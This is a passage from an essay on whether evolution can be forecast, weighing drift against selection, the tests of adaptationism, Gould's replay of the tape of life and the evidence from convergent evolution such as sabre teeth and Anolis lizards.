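|---|---|---|
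| $1/(2N)$ | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| Beneficial mutation | 1 in 1,961 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Neutral mutation | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Harmful mutation | 1 in 2,041 | practically zero |

In the small population, $s$ is a fiftieth of $1/(2N)$, and helpful and harmful mutations are almost equally likely to spread. In the large one, $s$ is 20 times $1/(2N)$, so the helpful mutation is 40 times as likely to spread as a neutral one, and the harmful one has no realistic chance of spreading. A model that considered only selection would predict the same genes for both populations and be badly wrong about the small one.

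The rule does little to weaken the models of sex ratios and mating, where the differences in fitness are larger. A dung fly that stops mating five minutes early loses half a percent of its fitness, and even for a difference that small, drift outweighs selection only in populations well below 100.

Drift also delays improvements. Gould and Lewontin warned against assuming that the right mutation will "eventually" occur and spread, since most new mutations disappear even when they are helpful. The wait is longer in smaller populations. If a mutation arises once in 100 million gene copies per generation and one in a thousand such mutations spreads, the average wait is about 50,000 generations in a diploid population of a million and about 5 million generations in one of 10,000.

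Mayr thought that biologists should turn to chance only after every selective explanation had failed, because nobody can prove that a change happened by chance. This is reasonable for a single trait with a unique history, but drift acting on many genes makes predictions of its own. In 1968 Kimura proposed the neutral theory of molecular evolution, according to which most differences in DNA and protein sequences, both within and between species, have no effect on fitness and owe their frequency to mutation and drift. If each copy of a gene acquires neutral mutations at a rate $u$ per generation, the population acquires $2Nu$ of them, and each has a chance of $1/(2N)$ of taking over. The rate at which new mutations become universal is therefore

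$$2Nu \times \frac{1}{2N} = u$$

The population size cancels out, so two separated lineages should accumulate neutral differences at a rate that depends only on mutation. This gives biologists a rough molecular clock for dating the lineages' common ancestor. The theory also implies that DNA should change fastest where changes matter least, and sites where a mutation leaves the protein unaltered do generally evolve faster than sites where it alters the protein. But some geneticists, including John Gillespie, argued that truly neutral evolution is rare. Biologists can use Kimura's calculation to predict roughly how many differences will accumulate, but not which ones, and they need no knowledge of the environment to do so.

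In the 2000s the geneticist Michael Lynch extended this reasoning to the structure of whole genomes. The genomes of animals and plants contain a great deal of DNA that bacteria mostly lack, including mobile elements, which copy themselves, and introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA copy of a gene before making a protein. Each additional stretch is slightly harmful on average, if only because it adds another place where mutations can do damage. Lynch argued that selection removes these additions in the huge populations of bacteria, but that in the much smaller populations of large organisms the harm is below $1/(2N)$ and the additions accumulate. Some of the extra DNA later acquired uses. On this view, our genomes first became complex because selection was too weak to remove the additions, so someone who assumed that selection produces the best possible genome would not have predicted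 their complexity.

Lynch's argument explains a broad pattern with one measurable quantity, population size. But the pattern is hard to interpret because species with small populations also tend to have large bodies and reproduce slowly, and many of them inherited both their way of life and their genome from common ancestors.

### Fifty traits

By the 1990s both sides had plenty of examples, but neither could show that its own were typical. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed to settle the matter by counting cases. They first distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the alternatives open to that population. The sickle-cell gene shows how selection can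 be important without producing an optimum. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the gene do better than people with none or two, so selection keeps the gene common. But selection cannot give everyone the best combination, because two parents with one copy each will on average pass that combination to only half their children.

Orzack and Sober defined adaptationism as the claim that most traits above the molecular level are locally optimal and that selection is enough to explain them. To test it for one trait, a researcher builds a "censored" model that includes selection but no other evolutionary force, and derives a numerical prediction. If the prediction fits the data, and adding drift, mutation or genetic constraints would not significantly improve the fit, selection is a sufficient explanation. Individuals must also fit the prediction equally well. This condition addresses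 Orzack's objection that studies of wasp sex ratios relied on averages.

They insisted on statistical standards because readers had judged the same results very differently. Randy Thornhill and John Alcock had written that one set of data on wasp sex ratios met the predictions "with incredible precision", while Egbert Leigh saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data.

After looking at hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets that met their requirements. One concerned the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, whose females either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. Each female makes about a dozen such choices in her six-week life. In New Hampshire the mix of digging and entering matched the model, and individual females did not differ significantly from one another. In Michigan the model failed. The other set concerned 12 strains of *Nasonia*, the wasp in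 Hamilton's sex ratio work. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none closely matched the predicted ratios, and the strains differed among themselves. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important in *Nasonia* but had not produced an optimum.

The New Hampshire result is weaker than it looks, because a small study can miss real differences between individuals. Orzack and Sober acknowledged that studying too few animals favours the optimality model. A forecaster who had tested the model in New Hampshire would have been wrong to apply it to the same species in Michigan, where it failed.

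To judge adaptationism in general, they suggested 40 or 50 suitable studies. They would accept adaptationism if, say, 45 out of 50 traits proved locally optimal, and they thought a test of this size might be possible within about ten years. It did not happen, and in 2010 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still described suitable studies as very few.

They also answered Parker and Maynard Smith, saying that revising a model's constraints after a failure is legitimate if independent evidence supports the new constraints and the revised model fits all the individuals. Without such limits, they argued, the word "optimal" loses its meaning.

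In *Testing Adaptationism*, a comment first published in 1996, Brandon and Rausher (2017) called both the definition of adaptationism and the test seriously flawed. Their main complaint about the test was that it favours selection. If a selection-only model fits the data, the test attributes the result to selection, even though a drift-only model might fit just as well. Gillespie had shown that a neutral model and a model with selection can produce exactly the same distribution of traits. Orzack and Sober had written that such cases call for more data, but their main statement of the test did not cover these cases.

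Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, agreed with the objection and suggested comparing models of similar complexity, some with their limited detail devoted to selection and others to drift or the rules of development. Selection comes out ahead if information about it predicts more than the same amount of information about anything else. This comparison is more useful to a forecaster with limited time and data.

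Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, doubts that any count could settle the question. Zhang imagines a population with three variants of a trait, in which drift eliminates the fittest and selection then spreads the second fittest. The fittest would have spread if drift had not eliminated it, and the second fittest had an advantage over the third only because of selection, so it makes little sense to ask which process was more important. Zhang also argues that nobody can draw a representative sample of traits, because there is no agreed list of all traits. These are strong objections to a verdict on evolution as a whole, but researchers can still test whether a selection-only model predicts a particular trait.

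### Which adaptationism would support a forecast

Godfrey-Smith argued that the dispute had lasted so long partly because people were defending three different positions under the name "adaptationism". Empirical adaptationism is the view that selection is so powerful, and variation so plentiful, that we can largely predict and explain what evolves by considering selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the great question in biology is why organisms look designed, and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that researchers should look for good design first, because this is a productive way to study organisms.

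None of these positions implies another. Godfrey-Smith conjectured that Richard Dawkins held the explanatory position without the empirical one, since Dawkins was willing to accept the neutral theory for most molecular change. Even if selection caused only 1% of genetic change, that 1% could include all the changes that make an eye work. Kimura disliked ranking questions this way, and objected when people called neutral changes "evolutionary noise". Dennett sometimes went further than the explanatory position, writing that adaptationist thinking "is not optional" and warning biologists not to underestimate the ingenuity behind apparently bad design. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick disputes the classification and argues that the other kinds depend on the explanatory one.

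Only empirical adaptationism would justify a forecast. Someone can believe that selection alone explains eyes and still have no idea whether a given lineage will evolve them, because that explanation could be true even if eyes were rare and took a long series of lucky mutations. Methodological adaptationism gives biologists a first hypothesis to test, and the method may be useful even if the hypothesis usually fails. Mayr defended the method largely for its usefulness, while holding that chance and other constraints keep selection from achieving perfection.

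A forecaster needs the empirical claim to be true only of the trait in question, not of most traits. Under Orzack and Sober's distinctions, predicting the direction of change may require only that selection be an important cause, as with the sex ratios of *Nasonia*. Predicting the amount requires selection to come close to being a sufficient explanation. In both cases, as Godfrey-Smith points out, "the power of selection" includes the supply of mutations, since a gene will not appear just because it would be highly advantageous.

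Comparing species can also provide evidence for such a claim. Sometimes a species shares a trait with a distant relative that has the same way of life, but not with a close relative that lives differently. Ecology is then a better guide to that trait than ancestry, as in Traub's fleas and other cases of convergence. Such comparisons show how often selection has overcome differences of ancestry in traits of that kind, which an optimality model of a single species cannot show.

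In 2009 Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith proposed that the truth of empirical adaptationism depends on the scale of the question. At a small scale, covering only a few peaks on the adaptive landscape, most populations may be at or near a peak, and a biologist who calculates where the peaks are can predict the populations' traits well. At the scale of all conceivable body forms, most forms have never evolved, and constraints often explain why. Success in predicting sex ratios is therefore little help in forecasting which new body forms will evolve.

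## Gould's replay of the tape of life, 1989

Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989), a popular book about a collection of very old and strange fossils, discussed the evolution of new body forms. Gould argued that the main groups of living animals descend from the few winners of something like a lottery, and that a second draw would have led to a different living world.

### The Burgess animals

The Burgess Shale is a deposit in the Canadian Rockies, a little over 500 million years old. The palaeontologist Charles Walcott discovered it in 1909, in what is now a quarry at most a city block long. Its fossils include many soft-bodied animals, which usually rot before fossilising. These animals lived soon after the Cambrian explosion, the geologically short period in which most animal phyla first appear in the fossil record. A phylum is a major group with its own basic body plan, such as the arthropods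 or the chordates (the group that includes vertebrates).

Walcott placed the animals in groups that still exist. In the 1970s Harry Whittington of Cambridge and his students Derek Briggs and Simon Conway Morris studied the fossils again and concluded that many did not fit the modern classification. *Opabinia*, for example, had five eyes and a nozzle on the front of its head. Berry (1998), in *Wonderful Crucible*, notes that Gould used this work to count nine new phyla among 28 kinds of animal, compared with only about 35 phyla alive today.

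Gould distinguished diversity, the number of species, from disparity, the range of body plans. By his account, the Burgess fauna had few species but greater disparity than all modern animals combined. Since then the number of species has grown while the number of designs has shrunk. Biologists have described nearly a million species of insects, but he counted only three basic designs among all living arthropods, against more than twenty in the Burgess Shale. Exceptional preservation does not explain the difference, because later deposits also preserve soft parts. People have been splitting the limestone of Solnhofen in Germany for more than a century without finding any animal outside the known groups.

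Fossils of animals with hard parts showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Gould and two colleagues charted how the number of genera rose and fell in 708 groups of marine invertebrates. Groups that arose in the Cambrian or the following period, the Ordovician, tended to have the most genera early in their existence, unlike later groups. This fits a history of early diversification followed by loss. But a count of genera does not measure the variety of body plans, and the pattern would look the same whether the lineages that died out were unlucky or inferior.

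### Ten survivors out of a hundred

The surviving designs may have been better, in which case they would win every time, or they may have been lucky. To distinguish these possibilities, Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess animals and letting it run again. If ten designs out of a hundred survive by luck, there are more than 17 trillion possible sets of survivors, and each replay would almost certainly produce a different one. Later animals would be variations on whichever ten were left. Gould wrote that in the actual history, no new phylum has appeared in the 500 million years since the Burgess animals.

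Any one group has a better chance of surviving a replay than the figure of 17 trillion suggests. In a fair draw, each design survives one time in ten, and two replays share one survivor on average. *Pikaia*, a small Burgess chordate that may have been an ancestor of the vertebrates, would survive in a tenth of all replays. Gould thought that humans would probably not appear again in a thousand replays, but odds that low require other unlikely events after the draw. For example, four independent steps with a one in ten chance each have a joint chance of 1 in 10,000.

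Gould suspected luck mainly because nobody could have predicted which groups would succeed. Among the Burgess worms, priapulids and polychaetes had about the same number of genera, and priapulids were much more numerous as individuals. Today there are some 8,000 species of polychaetes, living almost everywhere in the sea, and about 15 of priapulids, all in harsh or marginal places. Polychaetes may owe their success to jaws, but they didn't evolve them until about fifty million years later, so an observer in the Cambrian would have had no basis for predicting it. Gould suggested that in a replay, priapulids might well have been the more successful group.

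This argument's step from what an observer could have known to what would have happened is doubtful. If polychaetes were likely to evolve jaws and priapulids were not, most replays would end as ours did, however much that surprised the observer. Gould admitted that the Burgess Shale records a single moment and contains almost no evidence of how the losers disappeared. He proposed a test on the echinoderms (starfish, sea urchins and their relatives), which went from twenty or thirty early groups to five and left a better fossil record. Nobody knew in 1989 whether the losing groups were still abundant when a mass extinction removed them, which would be strong evidence of a lottery, or had declined slowly at various times, which would be evidence against one.

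Gould had better evidence about mass extinctions in general. David Raup had estimated that the end-Permian extinction killed 96% of species, and with so few survivors, chance alone could eliminate whole groups. David Jablonski had found that the traits that help marine molluscs survive or form new species in ordinary times made no difference in a mass extinction, although a wide geographic range did help.

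Gould doubted that survival was mostly random. He thought survivors usually had some feature that had evolved for another reason and happened to be useful in the catastrophe. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, form dormant spores when the seasonal supply of nutrients runs out. These spores may have let them survive a long darkness at the end of the Cretaceous, when most other plankton populations collapsed. A biologist who knew exactly why selection had favoured the spores could not have predicted the diatoms' survival without also knowing what kind of catastrophe was coming.

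### Fins and dinosaurs

Gould then described seven turning points between the first complex cells and human beings, including the move of vertebrates onto land. In most fishes, the fin has a bar along the line of the body and many thin parallel rays, which could not carry an animal's weight. The lobe-finned fishes, a small group that includes the lungfish and coelacanths, had a fin with a strong central axis that pointed away from the body and had branches along it. The axis could evolve into the main bones of a leg, and the branches into toes. The fin must have evolved for some use in the water, perhaps for pushing along the bottom, and an observer at the time would have had no reason to expect these uncommon fishes to give rise to land vertebrates. Gould concluded that if their lineage had died out, insects and flowers would have dominated the land.

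That conclusion assumes that no other fish would have evolved a way to walk in the hundreds of millions of years since. Mudskippers, which are not lobe-finned, move across mudflats, though Gould pointed out that they drag themselves along instead of striding. His example is strong evidence that the land vertebrates we know depended on one kind of fin, but weaker evidence that no vertebrates would have lived on land without it.

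Gould made a similar argument about mammals. They appeared at about the same time as the dinosaurs, and for their first hundred million years, roughly two thirds of their history, they stayed small while dinosaurs dominated, with no trend towards larger bodies or brains. Then the dinosaurs died out, probably after an asteroid hit the Earth. Mammals may have survived because they were small, and they were probably small because dinosaurs already occupied the habitats of large land animals. This history is fairly good evidence that mammals were not about to outcompete the dinosaurs, but weaker evidence about what they would have done in the next 66 million years if the dinosaurs had survived.

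### Two thought experiments

Beatty points out in the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required* that Gould described the replay in two ways. In some passages, the tape runs again "from an identical starting point". In others, Gould wrote that if we "alter any early event, ever so slightly", evolution will take a radically different course. The two versions roughly match the two meanings of contingency that Blount and colleagues found in the literature.

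Beatty's article *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) calls these two meanings of contingency unpredictability and causal dependence. Identical populations can diverge because mutations are random and their order matters. A different past can also change the outcome, because ancestry limits the variation that selection can work on. A marble released inside the rim of a bowl has neither property. It always settles at the bottom, and its final position carries no trace of where it started. Whales have no legs, like fish, but they do carry a trace of their past in the remnants of a pelvis from ancestors that walked.

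In Beatty's combined definition, the earlier events in a contingent history are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but do not guarantee it. The lobed fin fits this well if Gould was right that vertebrates could not have walked onto land without it. The success of mammals after the dinosaurs fits less easily. Beatty assumes that the environment changes the same way in every replay, so the asteroid would strike each time. The mammals' success depended on the impact, but it was unpredictable only if another group might have taken over afterwards. Gould thought that birds might have. He believed that *Diatryma*, a flightless bird about two metres tall that lived in North America and Europe after the dinosaurs died out, was a fierce predator, but palaeontologists now generally think it ate plants. His South American example is stronger, because a different family of giant birds there did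 hunt, and competed successfully with predatory mammals for millions of years.

Beatty argues that Gould mainly had the identical version in mind, since Gould described his key experiment as starting with all the Burgess animals present and repeating the losses. Removing *Pikaia* before the replay begins may show that its survival mattered, but not whether it survived by luck. However, if every event has a determining cause, the identical version will always produce the same history. Beatty accepts this and reads Gould as believing in real chance.

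### Radical contingency

Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, restate Gould's claim in a way that requires no position on determinism. They call an outcome merely contingent if it depends on an event that might not have happened, even if that event was very likely. An outcome is radically contingent if it depends on events that are unlikely to recur in the vast majority of alternative histories. They use the term "radical contingency thesis" for Gould's claim that any replay would take a radically different path. They read it as a general claim about the large-scale outcomes of evolution, and contrast it with the view that these outcomes would be much the same even from very different starting conditions.

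The thesis therefore concerns how often an outcome occurs across possible histories. Gould usually explained it in terms of what an observer could have foreseen, which Powell and Mariscal consider misleading. Suppose someone in the late Cretaceous had seen the asteroid coming and worked out that the dinosaurs would die and the mammals would spread. The rise of mammals would have been foreseeable, but still radically contingent if few other histories include such an impact around that time. Conversely, an observer who knows too little may fail to foresee something that occurs in nearly every replay.

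This distinction allows for some forecasts even if Gould was right. A forecaster works within one history and may know which unlikely events have already happened, so the next step may be quite predictable. Gould's thesis is a much greater problem for someone who ignores history and tries to predict from selection alone, for example, the anatomy of animals on another planet.

An event can also be rare in any one lineage but common across histories, just as a mutation that usually dies out will probably spread if it arises often enough. For Powell and Mariscal, a key question is whether a single history of life contains enough attempts to make improbable outcomes probable. Whether an outcome recurs also depends on where the replay starts, since complex organisms might reliably evolve a feature even if the first complex cell was a fluke. Gould's thesis covers so many outcomes that a handful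 of robust ones would refute only parts of it.

### Laws of biology

Gould often linked contingency to a lack of biological laws. Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, made this a general argument. He claimed that every generalisation about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry or describes a contingent outcome of evolution. A contingent generalisation may be true, but it is not a law. Beatty illustrated the difference with a borrowed example. Suppose that no solid ball of enriched uranium and no solid ball of gold is a hundred metres across. A uranium ball of that size is impossible because it would far exceed the critical mass, but nothing we know about gold rules out a gold one.

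Beatty argues that even Mendel's first law is a contingent result of evolution. Under this law, half of an organism's eggs or sperm carry one member of a pair of genes and half carry the other. But genes influence how eggs and sperm form, some genes get into more than half of them, and selection might have made such a bias normal. Rules like this can fail because conditions change and selection no longer favours what it once made common. Beatty puts more weight on a second reason. The same selection pressure on the same starting material can have different results, because mutations are random and there is often more than one good solution. Under Bergmann's rule, for instance, warm-blooded animals are larger in colder climates, since a large body loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also keep an animal warm, and the rule has many exceptions.

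Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, replied that when a rule depends on history, there should be another rule that does not. Suppose that "if $P$, then $Q$" is true today only because some set of conditions $I$ held in the past. Then consider the longer statement:

$$\text{If } I \text{ holds at one time, then "if } P\text{, then } Q\text{" will hold afterwards.}$$

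This longer statement does not depend on whether $I$ ever held and can be put in terms of probabilities if necessary. Since Beatty says past conditions caused Mendel's ratio, Sober thinks we should expect some such statement to be true. He agrees there are no empirical laws of evolution, but he also counts mathematical truths about how populations change as laws. Kimura's model of neutral evolution is true as a set of if-then statements, whatever proportion of genes it applies to.

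The two philosophers therefore disagree more about the word "law" than about evolution. Sober's longer statement is a conditional prediction, like the earlier one about antibiotic resistance, so a forecaster must still find out whether $I$ holds before using it. Where several solutions would work, the statement may give only the odds of each. Powell and Mariscal add that discovering biological laws would not by itself refute radical contingency, because a law whose conditions almost never occur does not make its outcome common across histories.

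Other philosophers have proposed biological laws. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, argues that evolutionary theory contains statistical laws. *Laws of biological design* (2010) gives the example of the shells of spherical viruses, which consist of $60T$ protein units, where $T = h^2 + hk + k^2$ and $h$ and $k$ are whole numbers. A shell can therefore have 60, 180 or 240 units but not 120, even if spherical viruses exist only by an accident of evolution. Beatty could answer that this rule follows from geometry, and that his thesis allows such rules.

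### The strange fossils find relatives

The fossils soon began to look less strange. In 1991 Lars Ramsköld and Hou Xianguang reported that Conway Morris had reconstructed *Hallucigenia*, one of the oddest Burgess animals, upside down. The right way up, it looked like a relative of the velvet worms, soft animals with many legs that still live in damp forests. Gould had listed *Wiwaxia* as a new phylum, but Berry reports that in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) Conway Morris placed it between two living phyla, the annelids (which include earthworms and polychaetes) and the brachiopods.

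Biologists now regard many of these animals as members of stem groups, extinct side branches that split off before the last common ancestor of a phylum's living members. A stem animal may have some of the phylum's features, lack others and have some of its own. Biologists place it by the newly evolved features it shares with other groups, so a feature found in no other animal doesn't help, however striking it is.

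Conway Morris had been the hero of *Wonderful Life*, but he now thought the Burgess animals were much less alien than Gould had described. He gave contingency some role but thought evolution was rather predictable within limits, citing convergence as evidence. He was interested in whether a given property would evolve, regardless of the lineage. Berry, who reviewed his book, was not convinced that the new classification settled much, since even if half of the supposed new phyla were not new phyla, the Burgess animals were still extraordinarily varied compared with anything before them.

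Powell and Mariscal also think the reclassification leaves the dispute open. A family tree shows how animals are related, but does not measure how different their bodies were or explain why some died out. They add that a narrow range of early forms would not help Gould's opponents either, because the best body plans could not have won out over many others if only a few of the possible ones ever arose.

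This defence works better for the general thesis than for Gould's argument from the Burgess Shale. If the early animals were mostly simple members of modern groups, there was less variety to lose, and replays from that point would be more alike. Gould accepted this for the Ediacaran animals, which lived just before the Cambrian. He supposed that if they were primitive corals, worms and arthropods, a hundred replays would usually produce "more and better of the same". He was drawn to Adolf Seilacher's view that most of them were a separate kind of life that failed, whereas Conway Morris linked them to corals and jellyfish. If the early range of designs was narrow, a defender of radical contingency has to start the tape earlier and argue that other designs could have arisen, which is hard to test with fossils because designs that never arose left none.

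### Broad channels and interesting details

Gould expected some features of life to recur if the tape were replayed. He suspected that the origin of life was a chemical necessity. He expected large animals to differ in shape from small ones, because volume grows faster than surface area, and he expected animals that move about to have matching left and right sides. He pictured physical laws as setting broad channels in which evolution must run. The channels might lead to two-sided animals with repeated parts, but they do not specify arthropods or vertebrates. He concluded that "almost every interesting event of life's history" was contingent, and said that he did not know whether this included the evolution of conscious intelligence in some form.

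Powell and Mariscal object to the word "interesting". Gould would presumably have agreed that fast swimmers tend to evolve streamlined bodies wherever complex life exists, and he gave no reason why biologists should find this less interesting than the parts of a particular body plan. He and Lewontin had criticised adaptationists for admitting that processes other than natural selection existed and then confining them to cases that did not matter. Powell and Mariscal point out that Gould treated predictable outcomes in much the same way.

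His concession also makes the thesis harder to test, because a defender can dismiss any repeated outcome as one of the broad forms that physical law was bound to produce. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree beforehand on how specific a prediction must be. Berry, for example, expects large predators in every replay. In South America, both a sabre-toothed marsupial and the giant birds filled that role. Both would have fit a prediction of a top predator, but only the marsupial would have fit a prediction of long canine teeth.

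## Convergent evolution as a reply to Gould, 1998 to 2026

The sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus* of South America was a relative of the marsupials. Its lineage had split from that of the sabre-toothed cats more than 120 million years earlier, yet both had long, curved, blade-like upper canines. Conway Morris centred his reply to Gould on cases like this, in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) and at greater length in *Life's Solution* (2003). The palaeontologist George McGhee compiled a more systematic catalogue, with family trees, in *Convergent Evolution* (2011).

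Neither Gould nor Conway Morris denied that accidents happen. In *If the World Began Again, Would Life as We Know It Exist?* (Nautilus, 2014), Conway Morris called it "daft" to deny them, but he thought selection would produce the same adaptations anyway, given enough years and enough mutating genomes.

### Many routes, few destinations

Powell and Mariscal break this reasoning into three claims: some design problems recur throughout the history of life, each has only a few workable solutions, and selection can reach those solutions from many different ancestral bodies. If all three are true, the accidents Gould described affect which lineage arrives at a solution and when, but not whether any lineage does. According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, Conway Morris compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path downhill and always reaches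 the ocean.

Swimming is a good example because the physics is simple. A short, blunt body leaves a turbulent wake that slows it down, while a very long, thin one has more skin for the water to rub against. For a given volume, drag is lowest for a spindle roughly four or five times as long as it is wide. Sharks, swordfish, ichthyosaurs and porpoises all have something like this shape, even though the ancestors of ichthyosaurs and porpoises walked on land. McGhee predicted that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would have it too.

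Convergence also occurs in plant chemistry. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme called rubisco, which sometimes takes up oxygen instead, especially in hot conditions. Maize and other C4 plants avoid most of this waste. They first bind the carbon into a four-carbon compound, usually in the outer cells of the leaf, and then release it at high concentration around the rubisco in the inner cells. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026) report in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* that C4 photosynthesis evolved independently at least 61 times, with different enzymes, biochemical pathways and leaf anatomies. CAM, a system that saves water by taking in carbon dioxide at night and storing it until daylight, evolved at least 66 times.

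The catalogues contain many more cases. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and insects evolved ears with a vibrating drum more than 20 times. This repetition is hard to explain if such outcomes depend on rare accidents.

### Sabre teeth in steel

Lineages might evolve the same trait because they inherited similar bodies, so repetition alone does not prove that there are few good solutions. It helps to measure how well the solutions work, as Pollock, Deakin and colleagues (2025) did for sabre teeth in *Functional optimality underpins the repeated evolution of the extreme "saber-tooth" morphology*. Mammals and their forerunners evolved sabre teeth at least five times, beginning about 265 million years ago. A canine tooth has to pierce flesh without breaking, and shapes that pierce better usually break more easily.

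The researchers recorded the shapes of 235 canines from 95 species, 25 of them sabre-toothed, and chose 14 teeth that covered most of the range. They printed these in stainless steel, all with the same surface area, and measured the force needed to drive each one 10 millimetres into a block of gelatin. They also used computer models to calculate the stress inside each tooth during a bite.

| | Force to puncture (newtons) | Stress in biting (megapascals) |
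|---|---|---|
| *Thylacosmilus* | 0.93 | 125.6 |
| *Smilodon* (a sabre-toothed cat) | 0.99 | 61.1 |
| *Barbourofelis* (a cat-like sabre-tooth) | 1.01 | 111.6 |
| Giant panda | 1.70 | 18.3 |

The sabre teeth needed 40 to 45% less force than the panda's tooth but came under three to seven times as much stress. Pollock and colleagues then scored every shape by how close it came to the best available compromises, where neither measure can improve without worsening the other. Most of the extreme sabre teeth were on a local peak in these scores. A second high-scoring region contained straighter, more ordinary canines, along with some mildly sabre-like ones.

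This is better evidence than another entry in a catalogue, because the scores don't depend on how often a shape evolved. But they measure performance in two tasks, not fitness. The curved canines of foxes and opossums scored badly, though these animals are doing well. The tests left out other uses of teeth, such as hooking and pulling, which probably explains the bad scores, as Pollock and colleagues also suggest. It might also explain the low scores between the two peaks, where several real sabre-tooths belong.

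No sabre-toothed predator is alive today. Pollock and colleagues think extreme specialisation made these animals vulnerable when large prey became scarce, because a lineage with such teeth could not easily return to a general diet. A forecast that sabre teeth will evolve again therefore depends on a supply of suitable prey, however well the teeth work.

Sabre-tooths are also less alike in their details. Grinham (2020), in *Functional diversity in morphologically similar sabre-toothed carnivores*, describes work by Lautenschlager and colleagues on 66 species, in which skulls of similar shape differed widely in how they worked. *Nimravus* is the only sabre-tooth known to have evolved a bony swelling on its lower jaw. In the simulations of *Mechanical function of the unique alveolar torus in the sabretooth Nimravus brachyops*, a larger swelling gave a stronger bite, especially with the mouth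 wide open, so other sabre-tooths would presumably have benefited from one too.

### Lizards on four islands

The *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of the Greater Antilles (Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico) may be the closest thing in nature to replaying evolution several times. Biologists recognise six types of anole, called ecomorphs, each adapted to a particular part of the vegetation. Twig anoles, for example, have short legs and creep along narrow branches, while trunk-ground anoles have long legs for running and jumping.

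Losos, Jackman and colleagues (1998), in *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards*, measured the lizards' bodies to check that the same types occur on different islands. They then used a family tree to test whether each type had evolved once and spread to the other islands. The tree indicated that the types had instead evolved independently on each island.

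The match is incomplete, since only 21 of the 24 possible combinations of six types and four islands exist. According to Jonathan Losos's *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (Anole Annals, 2013), Jamaica lacks grass-bush and trunk anoles, and Puerto Rico lacks trunk anoles. Some islands also have specialists without a counterpart elsewhere, such as a leaf-litter anole on Hispaniola and a group of snail-crushing anoles on Cuba that look like chameleons.

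Mahler, Ingram and colleagues warned in *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis* that some matching would occur by chance. Suppose two islands have 20 species each, and every species falls at random into one of ten types. A species on one island then has an 88% chance ($1 - 0.9^{20}$) of having at least one counterpart on the other, so a list of striking pairs would prove very little.

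In *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013), Mahler, Ingram and colleagues therefore compared whole faunas with simulations of chance. Their data included limb length, head length and the number of scales on the toe pads. In one test, they calculated how much each species differed from the most similar species on another island, and the average difference was much smaller than in the simulations. In the other, they combined the measurements with the lizards' family tree, estimated the smallest number of adaptive peaks that would account for the lizards' history, and counted how often separate lineages had moved to the same peak. This had also happened far more often than expected by chance.

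They also concluded that an island's area affects how readily lineages reach new peaks. The distribution of types fits this conclusion, since the missing types are absent from the two smaller islands and the two unmatched specialists mentioned above live on the two larger ones. Even a design that selection favours may need many attempts to evolve. The number of species is less regular than the set of types. Losos, Glor and colleagues report in *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence* that a single branch of one ecomorph on one island can contain up to 14 ecologically similar species.

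According to Losos, Gould once told a reporter that his replay was about grand patterns deep in time, not small changes in lizards. Kevin de Queiroz, an author of the 1998 paper, doubted that the anoles contradict Gould. He thought Gould would have denied that the same species would evolve again, but perhaps not that the same ecomorphs would. Mahler replied that Gould had applied his argument to mammals and predatory birds of the last 66 million years, the same era in which the anoles diversified. Mahler's argument is more convincing, since it is hard to see why Gould's claim should cover giant birds but not lizards.

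### The lineages that did not converge

In a 2010 review, Losos wrote that radiations repeated in this way are rare. They usually involve closely related species that disperse poorly and live on islands or in lakes in the same region. The catalogues of convergence do not show how rare they are, because they list only the cases where convergence occurred. To know how reliably a problem leads to a particular solution, we also need to count the lineages that faced the problem and did not evolve that solution.

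Suppose a trait has evolved independently in 20 lineages. That is 80% of the lineages that faced the same problem if there were 25 of them, but only 1% if there were 2,000. The catalogue has the same 20 entries either way. At a rate of 1%, a forecast that a particular lineage will evolve the trait would almost always be wrong, but a forecast that at least one of many lineages will do so could still be safe, as with new mutations.

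Powell and Mariscal accept that failures may far outnumber successes. The vast majority of lineages with eyespots, for instance, never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. They reply that Gould's thesis concerns whether an outcome would occur at all in other histories, so even a few truly independent successes count against it. They also point out that nobody has a clear rule for deciding which lineages faced the same problem. The first reply is sound, but it defends only predictions about life in general. The difficulty of counting failures is more of a problem for the forecaster than for Gould, because the forecaster needs that count to calculate a success rate.

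Some animals have no close counterpart anywhere. One is the platypus, which Losos discusses in *Improbable Destinies* (2017). Streams outside Australia also have plenty of small animals to eat, but no other mammal has become a duck-billed, egg-laying swimmer that finds its prey by electric sense. A supporter of Conway Morris could answer that the platypus's traits have evolved elsewhere, since several groups of fish have an electric sense and webbed feet are common. But predicting the separate traits doesn't predict their combination in one animal. The elephant's trunk is a similar case. Tapirs have a short, flexible snout, but most large plant-eating mammals reach their food with some combination of neck, lips and tongue.

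Losos and Ricklefs (2009) point out that evolution on isolated islands has often produced animals and plants unlike those found anywhere else. Before people arrived in New Zealand, its only land mammals were bats. Birds did some of the jobs that mammals do elsewhere. The large browsers were moa, which lacked even the remnants of wings, and kiwi probed the soil for worms at night. A forecaster would have been right to expect large browsers but wrong to expect something like a deer. The comparison is not a clean experiment, since New Zealand also differed from the continents in size, climate and predators.

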